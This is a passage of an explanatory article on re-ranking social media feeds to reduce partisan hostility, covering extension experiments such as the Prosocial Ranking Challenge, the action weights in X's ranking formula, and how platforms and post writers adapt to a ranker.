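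The extension did not re-rank anyone's feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it re-ranked the treatment group's feeds but not the control group's. Before the re-ranking began, about a tenth of the posts that participants saw met the four-attitude threshold.

In the trial of 727 people, reducing exposure to hostile posts raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other trial, of 529 people, adding hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees. Each result is only just statistically significant, but the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

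In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger (by 5.1 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.7 points) when exposure fell. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The participants were American partisans who used X on a computer during the 2024 election campaign and saw at least some political content, so the effect may be smaller for other users. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it is unknown whether the warmer feelings lasted.

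### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same approach, with results for 9,386 people who used an extension on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers chose three ranking methods through a competition, added two of their own and assigned each participant to one of the five or to a control group.

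Two of the methods only re-ordered posts and comments. One promoted "bridging" qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also demoted insults and outrage. Two more replaced some political posts, one with posts that contradict party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last method added news from 95 sources.

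Across all five methods, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own side. The estimates for all five methods had the same sign, but only two were individually significant: the method that promoted bridging posts and demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044).

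This is modest evidence for a small effect. The pooled result is significant at the 5% level, but hostility was one of ten main outcomes, and the researchers found no significant change in empathy across party lines, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The study's strength is that it lasted six months, long enough for a novelty effect to wear off.

Re-ranking had mixed effects on the proxy. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume a platform has reached the point where any social improvement reduces engagement. The extension did not cover phones, where most people use social media, so total use may have changed differently.

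Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Of the two methods that clearly reduced hostility, adding news caused the largest decline in experience of any method (0.068 standard deviations). Promoting bridging posts and demoting outrage had no significant effect on experience, so it looks like the better compromise.

### Penalties inside X's ranking formula

X has penalties of its own. Its ranking model predicts about sixty things that a viewer might do with a post, such as liking or reporting it, and a separate formula combines the predictions:

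score = Σ (weight of action i) · (predicted probability of action i)

The weights are outside the trained model, so X can change a penalty without retraining the model. Social Media Today lists values from the code that X published in August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
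| Choosing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and that the formula does not count other people's reports. Many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any influence.

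Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking each of two posts. The calm post has a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The provocative post has an 8% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.234 = 0.216 and ranks higher. The penalty reverses the order only if the provocative post's chance of a report is above about 0.13%. If a post's total is negative, the code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, which puts it below every post with a positive total.

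A weight also matters only relative to the other weights. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about later versions of the code, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, making it 29% larger in magnitude, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Relative to likes, the penalty became lighter, since it equaled about 86 likes in August and 79 in December.

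These penalties apply to posts that the viewer is likely to object to. A partisan who enjoys an attack on the other party is unlikely to mute or report it, so it receives almost no penalty, while Piccardi and colleagues' critic would move it down. The penalties also don't appear to have removed provocative posts from the feed. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports research on posts designed to make people angry, although a finding about the whole ranking can't show how well any single weight works.

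### The candidates come from the original system

A re-ranker can only choose among the outputs that the original system generates. If the system produces a good answer 1% of the time, 16 samples contain at least one good answer only 15% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 samples, but re-ranking that many can make a rare harmful output up to 300 times as frequent as it was originally.

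X does most of its selection before an extension can act. According to JOPR, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. An extension therefore works with only about 1% of the candidates, which X has already chosen for predicted engagement. It can push hostile posts down, but if all 35 are hostile, it has no others to show instead.

Adding posts from elsewhere, as the news method did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, avoids this problem, but someone then has to find and vet them. Open networks are another option. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change.

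### The original system may adapt

Re-ranking can also change which candidates X supplies. X's model uses each viewer's recent activity both to find posts and to score them, so a person who sees and therefore replies to fewer hostile posts should receive different candidates. This could help if the model learns to supply fewer hostile posts. It could also leave the re-ranker badly tuned, as in a correction cascade, because its thresholds suit the old mix of posts.

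Browser experiments can capture some of this adaptation in individual participants, but they can't show what would happen if a platform re-ranked everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect the wider effects to be favourable. They cite evidence that less polarised users share less polarising content, and argue that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it.

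People who write posts can also adapt to the critic without changing in the way its designers hoped. When Twitter (now X) first released its ranking code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that publishing the formula could help people game it. A reply now carries ten times the weight that a like had in August. Mick describes labels that X introduced in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's score, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this step was active. A "bridging" score that decided what millions of people saw would give writers a similar reason to imitate compassion and reasoning. The classifier's accuracy on posts written before the score came into use would not show how well it could tell imitation from the real thing.
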